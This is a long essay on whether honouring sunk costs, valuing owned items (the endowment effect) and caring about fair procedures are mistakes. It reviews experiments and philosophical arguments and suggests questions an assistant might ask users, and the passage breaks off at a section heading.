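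In imaginary scenarios, people honoured sunk costs that someone else had paid, which rules out the idea that people persist only to justify their own past decisions. Politeness isn't a full explanation either, since the effect did not depend on how close people were to the buyer, or on whether the buyer would see them honour the cost. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reported the first experiments to test whether other people's costs change what someone actually does.

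None of this yet shows that honouring sunk costs is a mistake. Ronayne and colleagues call the sunk cost effect a fallacy only if the person also wrongly believes that the option they stick with is better for them. Olivola told Time that the effect becomes a fallacy when it makes people unhappy or worse off.

There is some evidence that having spent money on a project gives people false beliefs about its prospects. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that could spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, although a rival was already selling a better one. When told the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 41 of 48 said they would go ahead, compared with 10 of 60 when told it had spent nothing. In a follow-up, students told that the money had already been spent put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for the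 others. Past spending doesn't make customers more likely to want the plane, so an assistant can correct that kind of belief on either reading.

### Keeping a sacrifice from having been in vain

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends some of these choices in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Kelly considers people who worked on a valuable project and can no longer complete it. By finishing it, someone else can keep their efforts from having been in vain, which Kelly calls redeeming those efforts. Although their work is in the past, what we do now can still affect whether it led to anything.

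Kauppinen applies a similar idea to a person's own past. In one example, a biologist has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified corn when the company offers her a well-funded laboratory. If she accepts, she will have to give up the campaign, and the company will quickly reverse what she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, even if a pill would make her and everyone around her forget the campaign. *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs, or One CAN'T Worry About Sunk Costs?* (Callahan, 2013) recounts a milder case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A couple who spent their lives building up a family restaurant refuse to sell it to a chain because they don't want their life story to be that of successful sell-outs.

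The value reading is very plausible for the biologist and the couple. But Kelly's reason for persisting applies only if the project can still succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Good generals let their soldiers die in vain* (2012) discusses the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, in which Allied troops landed in Ottoman territory and were soon stuck in trench warfare. Lieutenant-General Charles Monro decided to evacuate them, and some soldiers said they hoped their dead comrades wouldn't notice them leaving. If the campaign was lost, staying could only have led to more deaths in vain.

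Even when a project can succeed, redeeming the past may cost too much. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, gives an example with numbers. Ben is a former alcoholic whose bad years count as −50 in his life as a whole. A job at a prestigious law firm would be worth 50 to him, and a job helping young offenders with addictions would be worth 30. If the second job fully redeems the bad years, they stop counting, and his total is 30 instead of the 0 he would have with the firm. If it redeems only a fraction $r$ of them, his total is

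$$-50(1-r) + 30 = 50r - 20,$$

so he should take it only if $r$ is above 0.4.

The same calculation applies to the evening course. If finishing redeems a fraction $r$ of the lost 90, then finishing gains the person $90r$ and loses them 20, so they should finish if $r$ is above 2/9. The threshold for λ was also 2/9, but λ measures how strongly someone feels the pull of the lost 90, while $r$ measures how much of that loss finishing would redeem. A person can have a λ of 1/3 and an $r$ of zero. On this version of the value reading, people can care about something real and still be wrong about whether persisting will achieve it.

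Liu also sets conditions on what counts as redemption. A songwriter moves to Los Angeles, struggles for years, and meets her partner while working in a coffee shop. She wouldn't have met him without moving, but the relationship doesn't redeem her sacrifices for music, because music plays no part in it. Similarly, finishing the course could give the 90 some point if the person would go on to use what it teaches, but meeting someone nice in the corridor would not.

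That leaves many ordinary cases uncovered. In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) objects that Kelly needs a fuller theory of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Playing him every day did nothing to redeem the decision to hire him. Kelly often writes of "sacrifices", but paying for a ticket or a dull course is hardly a sacrifice.

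People may also invent a redeeming purpose for their past efforts afterwards. Kelly cites Gilbert Harman's observation that people often carefully choose new goals that will make their past efforts useful. Someone who discovers an interest in Byzantine pottery only after paying for the course may be doing this, although some people acquire real interests this way.

### Hiding a misfortune

Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, offers a reason that does cover tickets. Doody says you suffer "diachronic misfortune" if your choices have led to an outcome you like less than one you could have reached by choosing differently. If you buy a $100 opera ticket and then stay at home, you would obviously have done better to stay at home without buying it. If you go, you can tell yourself and others that you wanted to see the opera all along. Doody thinks we feel inclined to honour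 sunk costs when persisting would make a story like this believable.

In one variation, you ask the box office to change a $1,000 note, and the clerk gives you nine $100 notes and, by mistake, an opera ticket. You have lost $100, but Doody thinks you wouldn't feel drawn to go, because having the ticket isn't evidence of what you wanted. In another, you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and it stays sunny all weekend. Nobody would wear the coat to get their money's worth, since everyone can see that it isn't raining.

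These are Doody's intuitions, not experimental results, but they are hard to explain if people honour sunk costs because they dislike waste. An unworn raincoat is wasted just as much as an unused ticket. Doody also asks why leaving a ticket unused should seem more wasteful than spending the evening at an opera you would rather not see. The same question applies to the person on the course, because finishing it wastes their evenings.

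People sometimes honour sunk costs by quitting, which is also hard to explain by a dislike of waste. Suppose someone buys a house to renovate and resell, and then the market falls. Finishing the renovation would now leave them with an overall loss, but a smaller one than selling immediately. They sell anyway because they paid for the house, though they would have finished the renovation if it had been a gift. Doody cites experiments by Chip Heath that found this kind of reversal, so an assistant that looked only for stubborn persistence would miss part of the effect.

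Doody doesn't defend persisting in every case either. Someone who falls ill on the night of the opera should stay in bed. In a blizzard so severe that nobody would believe you wanted to go out, Doody expects the pull to honour the sunk cost to disappear. Doody also agrees with the business textbooks that honouring sunk costs is irrational if your main aim is to make money.

Doody's reason less clearly applies when nobody is watching, for example if the person on the course lives alone and has told no one about it. Doody replies that we are also an audience for our own stories. He adds that people came to want flattering stories because groups prefer reliable partners, but now want them for their own sake. He compares this to a taste for sweet things, which presumably evolved because sugar provides energy. It is not unreasonable to enjoy a sweetener that provides none. Doody also argues that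 members of a community would find it harder to trust and cooperate with one another if they kept up appearances only when watched.

This last argument shows that it may be good for people to have the desire, but not that they gain anything by acting on it when nobody is watching. The sweetener is harmless, whereas finishing the course costs 20. So the case for finishing in private depends on how much the person values the story itself. Doody notes that people find it hard to convince themselves that nothing went wrong once they know they are trying to. Someone who has told an assistant that the course is a disappointment has already partly given up the flattering story, and asking them why they want to finish might remove the rest of their reason.

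Olivola's results suggest that Doody's explanation is incomplete as well. If a stranger drove 55 minutes to buy a cake, the drive isn't your misfortune, so you have no need to hide it by finishing your slice.

The people who kept the worse lottery after earning it are harder to defend than the opera-goers. Their work had also earned them the chance to swap, so it would have contributed to getting the better lottery too, and Kelly's reason gives them no grounds to refuse. Swapping wouldn't have revealed any misfortune either, because it led to the best result available. Ronayne and colleagues also tested how well participants override a tempting first answer. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher were about 11 percentage points less likely to keep the worse lottery. We would expect this pattern if keeping it was a mistake, although people who score well can also have unusual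 values.

### Self-control, reputation and information

Another defence is that honouring sunk costs is useful. In one version of Doody's opera example, you find opera boring but want to become someone who appreciates it, so you buy a ticket to make yourself go. Many people buy gym memberships for the same reason. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that this works only if you know you tend to honour sunk costs. Robert Nozick also thought the habit makes people more careful about what they start, since they know they will have to see it through.

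If the person on the course paid in advance to stop themselves dropping out, an assistant that talks them into quitting undoes a deliberate plan. But their reason to finish is then the plan, not the money already spent, so this defence doesn't cover someone who paid only to have the option of attending. And even if honouring sunk costs is a useful habit, it isn't sensible every time, as with the boat owner who kept paying for a rotten hull.

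Persisting can also impress other people. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, reports two experiments with 2,198 participants, from a project with Charles Dorison and Jennifer Lerner. Observers placed 29% more trust in people who put more into a failing course of action than in people who cut back, and those who persisted were in fact 15% more trustworthy. In separate experiments with 2,754 US adults, people who persisted after an earlier investment came across as warmer and more competent than people who stopped. Without an earlier investment, people who stopped made the better impression.

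A good reputation is a future benefit, so even a strict defender of the bygones principle can count it as a reason to honour sunk costs. But the benefit depends on somebody noticing, and Weatherson doubts that it supports a general policy. He compares such a policy to throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which is useful until circumstances change.

A past investment may also be evidence that something is worthwhile. Someone who paid 90 in the spring presumably had reasons to think the course was worth it, and may have forgotten some of them, whereas the raffle winner never had to decide whether it was. Having paid is therefore a good reason not to quit after one dull class. After several weeks, though, attending the course has told the person far more about it than the fact that they once paid for it. Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, suggests that a bias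 towards persisting may help individuals learn, which also matters most near the start.

Finally, some people have no settled preference to get wrong. According to IESE, a business school, a paper by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argues that people sometimes can't rank their options, choose one more or less arbitrarily, and then reasonably stick with it for consistency. This argument can help someone torn between two equally appealing courses, but not someone who already thinks that finishing is worse by 20.

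### When other people bear the cost

The effect looks worst when persisting harms others. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine developing a drug that required killing 100 more laboratory monkeys, although another company was already selling a cheaper and more effective cure. Some participants read that they had already killed 900 monkeys, and others that they had killed none. In a second story, participants were building a highway that required bulldozing 100 more people's homes, although another branch of government had a better solution to the traffic.

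People were more willing to continue a project if they had already killed monkeys or bulldozed homes for it, by 0.68 and 0.83 standard deviations respectively. In versions with pine trees or empty government land instead, the effects were only 0.26 and 0.36. The difference between the harmful and harmless versions was statistically reliable only for the highway project (homes versus empty land), and Meyers and colleagues note that people may simply have seen monkeys and homes as larger investments.

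In a further experiment, participants judged continuing to be more morally acceptable after earlier killing or demolition, by about a third of a standard deviation. Across the three experiments, Meyers and colleagues excluded about a third of recruits because they failed comprehension questions, so the results come from fairly attentive readers.

Killing 100 more monkeys for an inferior drug would not give the first 900 deaths a purpose. Any participants who thought it would were mistaken. Some may have sincerely wanted to finish what they had started, but acting on that wish would harm the monkeys and the homeowners. An assistant can accept that someone values finishing without treating that as a reason to harm others.

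### What an assistant could ask

Honouring a sunk cost is most likely a mistake when persisting would not make the earlier investment worthwhile, as with the worse lottery, the unpromising plane and the inferior drug. It most likely reflects something people value when they have considered what they would give up and can still complete something worthwhile or protect what they have already achieved. Tickets and dull courses fall in between, and there the answers to a few questions could change the assistant's view of which explanation applies.

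| Question | Answer that favours error | Answer that favours value or another good reason |
|---|---|---|
| What would finishing do for what you have already put in? | "I'd get my money back." | "I could use it for the work I've been planning." |
| Did you want that before things started going badly? | "I've only just thought of it." | "It's why I signed up." |
| Did you pay in advance to make yourself go? | "No, I wanted the option." | "Yes, I knew I'd be tempted to quit." |
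| Is anyone relying on you to finish, or would anyone mind if you stopped? | "Nobody knows I'm going." | "My study partner would be stuck." |
| Finishing will take ten more evenings. Does wasting those bother you too? | "I hadn't thought of that." | "Yes, but I'd mind giving up more." |
| How bad would it have to get before you stopped? | "I can't stop now, whatever happens." | "If I started missing work, I'd drop it." |

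An assistant should probably ask only one of these questions about a 90 course, and the first will often be enough. If the person can say what finishing would achieve, the assistant can plan around that reason. If they can't, and nobody else is involved, they are more likely to be making a mistake, though they may still mind waste without being able to explain why.

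## Is valuing what one already owns a mistake?

Students who were given a free mug a few minutes ago want about 7 dollars to sell it. Unlike someone who enrolled in a dull course and can't explain why they are finishing it, these students have lost nothing, so they have no sacrifice to redeem or misfortune to hide. If their price isn't a mistake, the justification must be something about owning the mug or selling it.

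### Asking prices and offers

Economists describe the endowment effect as a gap between two prices. A person's willingness to accept is the smallest sum they would take to give something up, and their willingness to pay is the largest sum they would spend to get it. Standard theory predicts that the two will be almost equal for a cheap item such as a mug, because getting one for free hardly changes a person's wealth.

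*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) used classroom markets to test whether people value a thing more once they own it. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value that differed from student to student. The experimenters then gave every second student a university mug that sold for 6 dollars in the bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the students without mugs marked the prices at which they would buy.

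Students got mugs according to where they sat, so about half of the 22 mugs should have been traded. But they made only four trades in the first round, and one or two in each of the next three. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had earlier made 33 token trades in three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicted. If a habit of asking high and offering low explained the few mug trades, it should have reduced token trades too. That test was easy to pass, though, because each student knew exactly what a token was worth to them.

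Later experiments added choosers, who picked between a mug and cash. These were the median values:

| | Owners | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs without price tags (77 students) | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| Mugs with price tags (117 students) | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Choosers and buyers gave fairly similar values, so most of the gap comes from reluctance to sell, not reluctance to spend. The effect also appears when no money is involved. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch in which 56% of students with a free choice took a mug over a bar of Swiss chocolate. Among students who already had the mug, 89% kept it, while only 10% of those who already had the chocolate swapped it for a mug.

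### Loss, confusion or caution

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The owner sees selling the mug as a loss, while the chooser sees taking it as a gain. The researchers regard loss aversion as a basic feature of people's preferences, not a mistake that experience would remove. But an owner can misjudge how bad the loss will be, for example by refusing 5 dollars for a mug they expect to miss but would have forgotten by the evening.

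Another possibility is that people like things more once they own them. *The endowment effect with different possession times and types of items* (Colucci, Franco and Valori, 2024) reports that Morewedge and colleagues separated owning from selling and found that ownership explained the gap between selling and buying prices better than loss aversion did. An owner who has come to like a mug more has a real preference, even if it formed in only ten minutes.

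Unpleasant items help test these explanations. Loss-averse people should keep whatever they have, good or bad, if the alternative is about equally good or bad. But Brenner and colleagues found that people who imagined facing either a speeding fine or traffic school preferred to switch to the other. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2018), in *Reversing the endowment effect*, tried this with small gambles, such as an 80% chance of losing 15 cents or a 40% chance of losing 30. People preferred to switch only when the researchers hid the alternative. In a further experiment, the researchers used a practice gamble to raise or lower people's expectations, and people then tended to give up even a good gamble if it fell short of what they expected. Pryor and colleagues conclude that loss aversion can still explain the results if people measure losses from their expectations as well as from what they hold.

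Another explanation is that participants misunderstand the experiment. In many studies, owners state the minimum price they would accept, and a random draw then sets the actual price. They sell if the draw is at least as high as their minimum, and keep the mug otherwise. Overstating the minimum can't raise the price, and it can lose the owner a sale they would have wanted. If this explanation is right, the gap is an error that arises because owners ask for more than they would accept, as they sensibly would when haggling.

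Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler tested this in 2005 by letting people answer anonymously and giving them paid practice before asking about mugs. The practice was 14 rounds with lotteries, four of which paid a guaranteed amount (Plott and Zeiler 2010, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*). After the practice, the gap for mugs disappeared.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*. They also found no gap for mugs, but found one for the lotteries. Plott and Zeiler had seen a lottery gap too, and reply that people were still learning the procedure in those rounds. They add that many of the lottery prices made no sense, and that sellers and buyers seemed to have different beliefs about the chances of winning.

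The mug gap may have disappeared because practice cleared up a confusion. Isoni and colleagues suggest instead that changes in the procedure, such as less emphasis on buying and selling, may have made giving up a mug feel less like a loss. The finding itself is also in doubt, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) failed to replicate it in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*.

The gap can also appear within the same person. In *The art of the deal*, 64 people acted as both buyers and sellers of lottery tickets at the same set of prices. They bought about 40% of the time, so to be consistent they should have sold about 60% of the time, but they sold 47%. Sentimental attachment is an unlikely explanation here, since few people feel it for a lottery ticket.

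Trading experience also seems to matter. The economist John List offered people at a sports memorabilia market the chance to swap one collectible for another. He reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) that the most experienced dealers showed no reluctance to trade. But dealers hold goods for resale, and Kahneman and colleagues had not expected an endowment effect for such goods.

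Engelmann and Hollard (2010) found that people they had forced to trade showed no endowment effect afterwards. They suggested that experience reduces uncertainty about trading itself rather than about which item one prefers. It is sensible to be wary of an unexpected swap when a stranger might be cheating you, but less so when an experimenter offers you a chocolate bar in a classroom. An assistant could reduce this wariness by explaining how a sale works.

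### Wanting a good deal

Sellers may also be trying to avoid a bad deal. Weaver and Frederick showed people the same candy with a price tag of either $1.49 or $4.00. With the higher tag, the average selling price rose from $1.58 to $2.88, but the average buying price rose only from $1.20 to $1.54. The sellers seem to have based their price on the candy's shop price, while the buyers mostly considered how much they wanted candy.

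Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, tested whether ownership also changes people's beliefs about what an item is worth. In one experiment, students valued a university water bottle, estimated its quality and guessed the prices of other bottles. Buyers and sellers both put its market price at about £5 and ranked its quality similarly. But sellers would accept a price near the 21st percentile of what they thought bottles cost, while buyers would pay only about the 5th percentile. Owning the bottle had not changed people's beliefs about its quality or price, but buyers wanted a bargain before they would take a bottle they didn't much need.

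Achtypi and colleagues consider both groups' behaviour broadly rational, given their beliefs about the market. This is clearly right if the owner can sell elsewhere. An owner who gets little use from a bottle but can sell it for £5 tomorrow should refuse £3 today. If there is no other buyer, an owner who values the bottle at £1 makes a mistake by refusing £3, unless they mind being underpaid for its own sake.

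Uncertainty about quality could have a similar effect. If you don't know which of two foods you will enjoy more, swapping could leave you better or worse off, and someone who is averse to losses will keep what they have. Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2017), in *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect*, tested this with unfamiliar vegetable crisps and lemonade. Of the people who tasted both before receiving a bundle of them, 46% swapped it for a different bundle, compared with 42% of those who had tasted nothing. Neither figure was reliably below the 50% that standard theory predicts, so there was no clear endowment effect that tasting could have removed.

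The earlier bundles had contained two packets of crisps and one bottle of lemonade, or the reverse, so nobody who swapped lost their only packet or bottle. In the follow-up, people received a single item. Only 36% swapped, and this time the reluctance was statistically reliable. People may be more reluctant to part with their only one of something, which is reasonable if they want to try it.

*What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?* (Zeiler, 2018) reviews more than 150 published studies and concludes that no single theory should be treated as the leading explanation for owners' reluctance to trade, and that the effect is too unstable to support general claims about owners. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a high asking price is an error or a measure of how much the owner loves the item.

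### Keeping a thing because it is that thing

None of these explanations captures why someone would keep an old mug that belonged to their grandmother. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered an explanation in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, not just to maximize the value in the world. On this view, a town shouldn't demolish a fine old library merely because a slightly finer one would fit on the site. Cohen called this "particular value". He also described "personal value", which a thing has for someone because of their own connection with it. His example was an eraser he had used for decades and wouldn't have wanted to exchange for a better one.

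Jacob Nebel used this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. If rationality only requires people's preferences to be consistent with one another, Nebel argued, it is hard to see what is wrong with preferring things as they are. If it also requires good reasons, Cohen may have supplied one, since we have a reason to preserve an existing valuable thing that does not apply to a merely possible replacement.

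A mug still exists after its owner sells it, so what Cohen calls its particular value is a reason not to smash it but usually not a reason to refuse 5 dollars for it. What he calls personal value is a reason to refuse, because the sale ends the owner's connection with the mug. The grandmother's mug has personal value, but a mug that an experimenter handed over ten minutes ago has had little time to acquire any. Cohen's argument therefore gives little support to the students who wanted 7 dollars.

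Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) proposed a way to detect unjustified attachment to the status quo. Its main example was human intelligence. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad needs to explain why the present level is the best one. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect bias. A good explanation can be that any change would bring disruption or risk.

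For the student's mug, the change is trading it for 5 dollars, and the opposite change is trading 5 dollars for a mug. Someone who already has a mug may not want a second, so we should ask what they would do if they had received the money instead. A student who would refuse both trades has to explain why they should keep whichever one they happened to get, and the fact that they now own it is a weak explanation.

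The preference for the grandmother's mug easily passes this test. The mug's owner wouldn't swap it for an identical copy, but if they had the copy, they would gladly swap it for the original. They want that particular mug, whereas the student prefers whatever they happen to have.

The reversal test has two limits. It can raise suspicion about people who have a good reason for their preference. For example, townspeople might keep their old library but would also have kept the new one if it had been there first. On Cohen's view, each building would deserve to stay once it existed. The test can also miss errors that don't depend on the status quo. Suppose the grandmother's mug really came from a jumble sale after she died. Its owner would still pass the test, although their attachment rests on a false belief.

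### Pricing both mugs

Suppose someone is moving house and asks an assistant to sell their belongings. They want 7 for a university mug they have just received and 40 for one that belonged to their grandmother, though similar mugs sell online for about 4. If the assistant took these prices as a measure of how much the owner values each item, it would conclude that they were attached to everything in the house, even the new mug.

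An assistant selling someone's belongings should keep two figures for each item, the price it advertises and the lowest price the owner would accept. Advertising a university mug at 7 is ordinary bargaining and needs no correction. The assistant would be making a mistake if it let the owner turn down a final offer of 4 for a mug worth 3 to them.

To find the lower figure, the assistant can ask a question that leaves no room for bargaining, such as "If 4 is the most anyone will ever pay, would you sell it or keep it?" Someone who has been asking high out of habit will probably sell. The assistant can also show the seller what similar mugs have sold for. A seller who wants a fair market price will ask for less, but someone who is attached to the mug has no reason to.

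Another comparison is what the owner would pay to get each mug back if it went missing in the move. They might pay 2 for the university mug, or not bother, but 40 for the grandmother's mug. People who bargain by habit ask high prices when selling and offer low ones when buying, so a high price in both cases is good evidence of attachment. The assistant can also ask whether it matters who gets the mug. Someone who refuses 30 from a stranger but would give the mug to a cousin for nothing is not holding out for money.

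How long someone has owned an item is a weaker clue, since a person can own a toaster for 20 years without caring about it. Colucci and colleagues asked people to imagine owning a mug, an Amazon gift card or a Spotify subscription for anything from a moment to a month. They found an endowment effect for all three, but no clear pattern with length of ownership. However, the ownership was imagined, and a month is short compared with how long a family might keep a mug.

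If the answers leave the assistant unsure, it should consider how easily the owner could undo a sale. They can replace the university mug for a few dollars, but they may never get their grandmother's mug back, so the assistant should leave hers out of the listings until they have clearly said that they want to sell it.

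## Is caring about fair procedure a mistake?

Selling the grandmother's mug by mistake would mainly hurt its owner, but procedures usually involve several people. In economics, the best-known defence of caring about procedures starts with two people who want something that only one of them can have.

### Why toss a coin?

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism with the following example. Suppose an impartial person has one good to give away, and two equally deserving people would benefit from it equally. Harsanyi's theory implies that giving it to the first, giving it to the second and tossing a coin are equally good. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

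*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) turned this into a family story, which *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells. A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either child.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, can't represent this preference if it counts only who ends up with the treat. Let $a$ be the value the mother places on Abby having it, $b$ the value she places on Ben having it, and $p$ the chance that Abby gets it. An option is then worth

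$$V(p) = pa + (1-p)b.$$

If $a$ is larger, the best choice is to give the treat to Abby, and if $b$ is larger, to give it to Ben. If both are 10, every option is worth 10, including the toss. No values of $a$ and $b$ make the toss better than both alternatives.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that we should follow, if anything, higher standards of rationality when we act for other people. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes this reply and Sen's answer that he didn't think a higher standard meant obeying the rule behind this formula. Harsanyi's reply works only if the formula is the right standard, which Diamond had questioned.

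Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the treat is worth 10 and a 50% chance of it is worth 6, tossing the coin is worth 12 in total across the two children, while simply giving the treat to one of them is worth 10. They think Ben benefited from his chance even though he didn't get the treat, which may seem odd. They add that on some moral views the toss is also better in a way that doesn't benefit either child.

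Suppose Abby wins the toss. Ben argues that their mother should toss again, because she preferred tossing to giving Abby the treat. On the numbers above, another toss is worth 12 and giving Abby the treat is worth only 10. The same would be true after every later toss, so a mother who considered only future outcomes would never give the treat to anyone. In Machina's example, the mother tells Ben that he has had his chance.

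Her answer depends on the past. A neighbour who also had one treat and two children, but hadn't tossed a coin yet, would face the same options and choose to toss. So this preference is history-dependent in the strict sense, and it violates the bygones principle.

Bradley and Stefánsson give a good reason for the mother not to toss again. If she tosses again because Ben lost, his overall chance of getting the treat rises to 3/4 and Abby's falls to 1/4, so the second toss would undo the fairness of the first. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the treat now belongs to Abby. We could make the mother's choice consistent by counting the toss as part of a comprehensive outcome. Unlike the investor who disliked Fiat shares only when Volkswagen was on offer, she can explain that one outcome is worse because it treats her children unequally.

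### Testing for outcomes and intentions

The mother might toss a coin only to avoid an afternoon of sulking, in which case she cares about a future outcome, not the procedure. Experiments on procedural preferences have the same problem.

Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, tested whether people benefit from a procedure apart from its results by comparing Swiss cantons, some of which make it much easier than others for citizens to force a popular vote on laws or spending. Foreign residents live with the resulting policies but can't vote. If strong voting rights helped people only by producing better policies, they should help citizens and foreigners about equally. More than 6,000 residents rated their life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Citizens averaged 0.55 points higher than foreigners in cantons where these rights were weak, and 0.80 points higher where they were strong.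 After adjusting for income, health and other differences, Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of citizens' benefit from stronger rights to the procedure itself.

Having the right to vote seemed to matter more than using it, since satisfaction had no clear relation to turnout. But Frey and Stutzer knew only each canton's turnout, not who had voted, and their estimates were imprecise, so voting could still bring some people satisfaction.

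Outcomes may also explain part of the main result, because citizens with more power could choose policies that suit citizens better than foreigners. Frey and Stutzer assume that this effect is negligible because Switzerland sets foreigners' economic rights almost entirely at the national level. The study supports the idea of procedural utility, meaning satisfaction that people get from a procedure apart from its results. But a voting right continues into the future, so the study doesn't show that people care how past decisions came about.

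Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, tested more directly whether people accept the same bad result more readily after a fair draw. In one of their games, a random draw selected an offer, and people were more willing to accept an unequal offer if the draw had been unbiased. Anger at a greedy opponent can't easily explain this, because no opponent chose the offer.

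Expected payoffs are harder to rule out as an explanation, since a biased draw gives the disadvantaged player less on average. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, argue that people who prefer fair lotteries to biased ones are therefore still comparing distributions of payoffs. That is a fair objection to calling the preference purely procedural, but the preference still depends on history. People see the offer after the draw is over, so if they accept an offer after a fair draw and refuse the same offer after a biased one, they are responding to a chance they no longer have.

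People don't seem to find a biased draw more acceptable because they agreed to it. In experiments that Oechssler (2025) registered as *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, one player had a 3/4 chance of winning £10 and the other had a 1/4 chance. The loser got nothing, but either player could cancel the result, which left both with £1. Disadvantaged players who had agreed to the draw did not cancel significantly less often than those who had no choice. Losers gained £1 by cancelling, which might have hidden an effect of agreement, but there was still no significant difference when cancelling left both players with nothing. The original design could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so agreement may have a smaller effect.

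Chlaß and colleagues tried to remove differences in both outcomes and intentions. In their experiment, a proposer divided 6 euros, either equally or in a way that gave the other player, the responder, nine times as much. A selfish proposer and one who wants equality would both choose the equal split, and the responder would have little reason to refuse it. The procedures differed in what the responder could do:

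| Procedure | Does the responder see the proposal before answering? | Can the responder block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Yes | Yes |
| Yes-no game | No | Yes |
| Dictator game | The answer has no effect | No |

The players made decisions in both roles and reported what they expected their opponents to do. Some made the same choices, and expected the same choices from their opponents, whichever procedure applied. These players were still willing to pay to use one procedure instead of another, though they should have been indifferent between them.

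Beliefs about outcomes or intentions are therefore unlikely to explain the players' choices, but fairness wasn't the only motive. Players who appealed to equal rights in a separate test of moral judgement were more likely to choose procedures that gave everyone equal decision rights or equal information. Other choices reflected how simple or efficient people thought the procedures were. The players chose between procedures after submitting their moves but before either procedure took effect, so their preference is consistent even with the bygones principle.

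A dispute over another experiment shows how hard it is to rule out outcomes as an explanation. Sugden and Wang had people play a card game in which the highest card won and one player could replace cards more often. The players could then take and destroy each other's winnings. Sugden and Wang interpreted the destruction as a response to unequal opportunities. Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, replies that if the extra replacements improved a player's chance of winning, the other player may simply have resented the worse odds. Chlaß adds that if the replacements didn't improve that chance, they weren't real opportunities. Sugden and Wang had tried to keep the difference in odds too small to notice, so Chlaß's first point depends on whether players noticed it.

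### Do people stick to a fair draw?

Machina's mother refuses to toss again, but many people in a similar position would toss again. Andreoni and colleagues asked students to help divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, one of which would win 10 dollars. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the students assigned the other ten. If the computer had given all of its tickets to family A, most students would give all of theirs to family B, so that each family had a 50% chance.

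Some students then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had assigned, and that they could reassign those tickets. The most common response was to give each family five. If a student does this, family A wins whenever one of the computer's tickets comes up, and half the time when one of the student's does. Its overall chance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4},$$

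the same advantage that Ben would get from a second toss. Across the four main groups, 44% of pairs of decisions followed this pattern, while in only 17% did students equalise the overall chances and then keep to their decision.

The students had nothing to gain and would never meet the families, so neither self-interest nor fear that a family would sulk explains why they cared about equal chances. Many cared strongly. In one group, students could add 5 dollars to the prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, and they refused 47% of the time.

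Among students who had twice switched from equalising the overall chances to splitting their own tickets evenly, more than half of later choices were to keep the option of revising, and only 17% were to give it up. If these students had wanted equal overall chances and had noticed that they kept undoing them by mistake, they should have been glad to give up the option. Another group gave instructions in advance, and 57% of those instructions also split the tickets evenly if one of those tickets turned out to be the winner. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of equalising the chances in whatever draw is still open.

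It is less clear that the students understood what the rule did. None of those who explained their decisions mentioned any tension between the decisions, and Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether the students had failed to work out the overall chances or didn't think those chances mattered. An assistant could find out which is true of a user by telling them that family A would now have a 75% chance overall. Someone trying to keep the overall chances equal would want to change their plan, while someone who sincerely holds the simpler rule would keep the plan.

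The experiment also makes Machina's mother look less typical. A minority of the students kept to the original draw. Those who revised ignored the part of the draw that was over, as the bygones principle recommends. But the chance to revise came as a surprise, and neither family had received anything yet. People may be much less willing to take a treat from Abby once she has it.

### Who flips the coin

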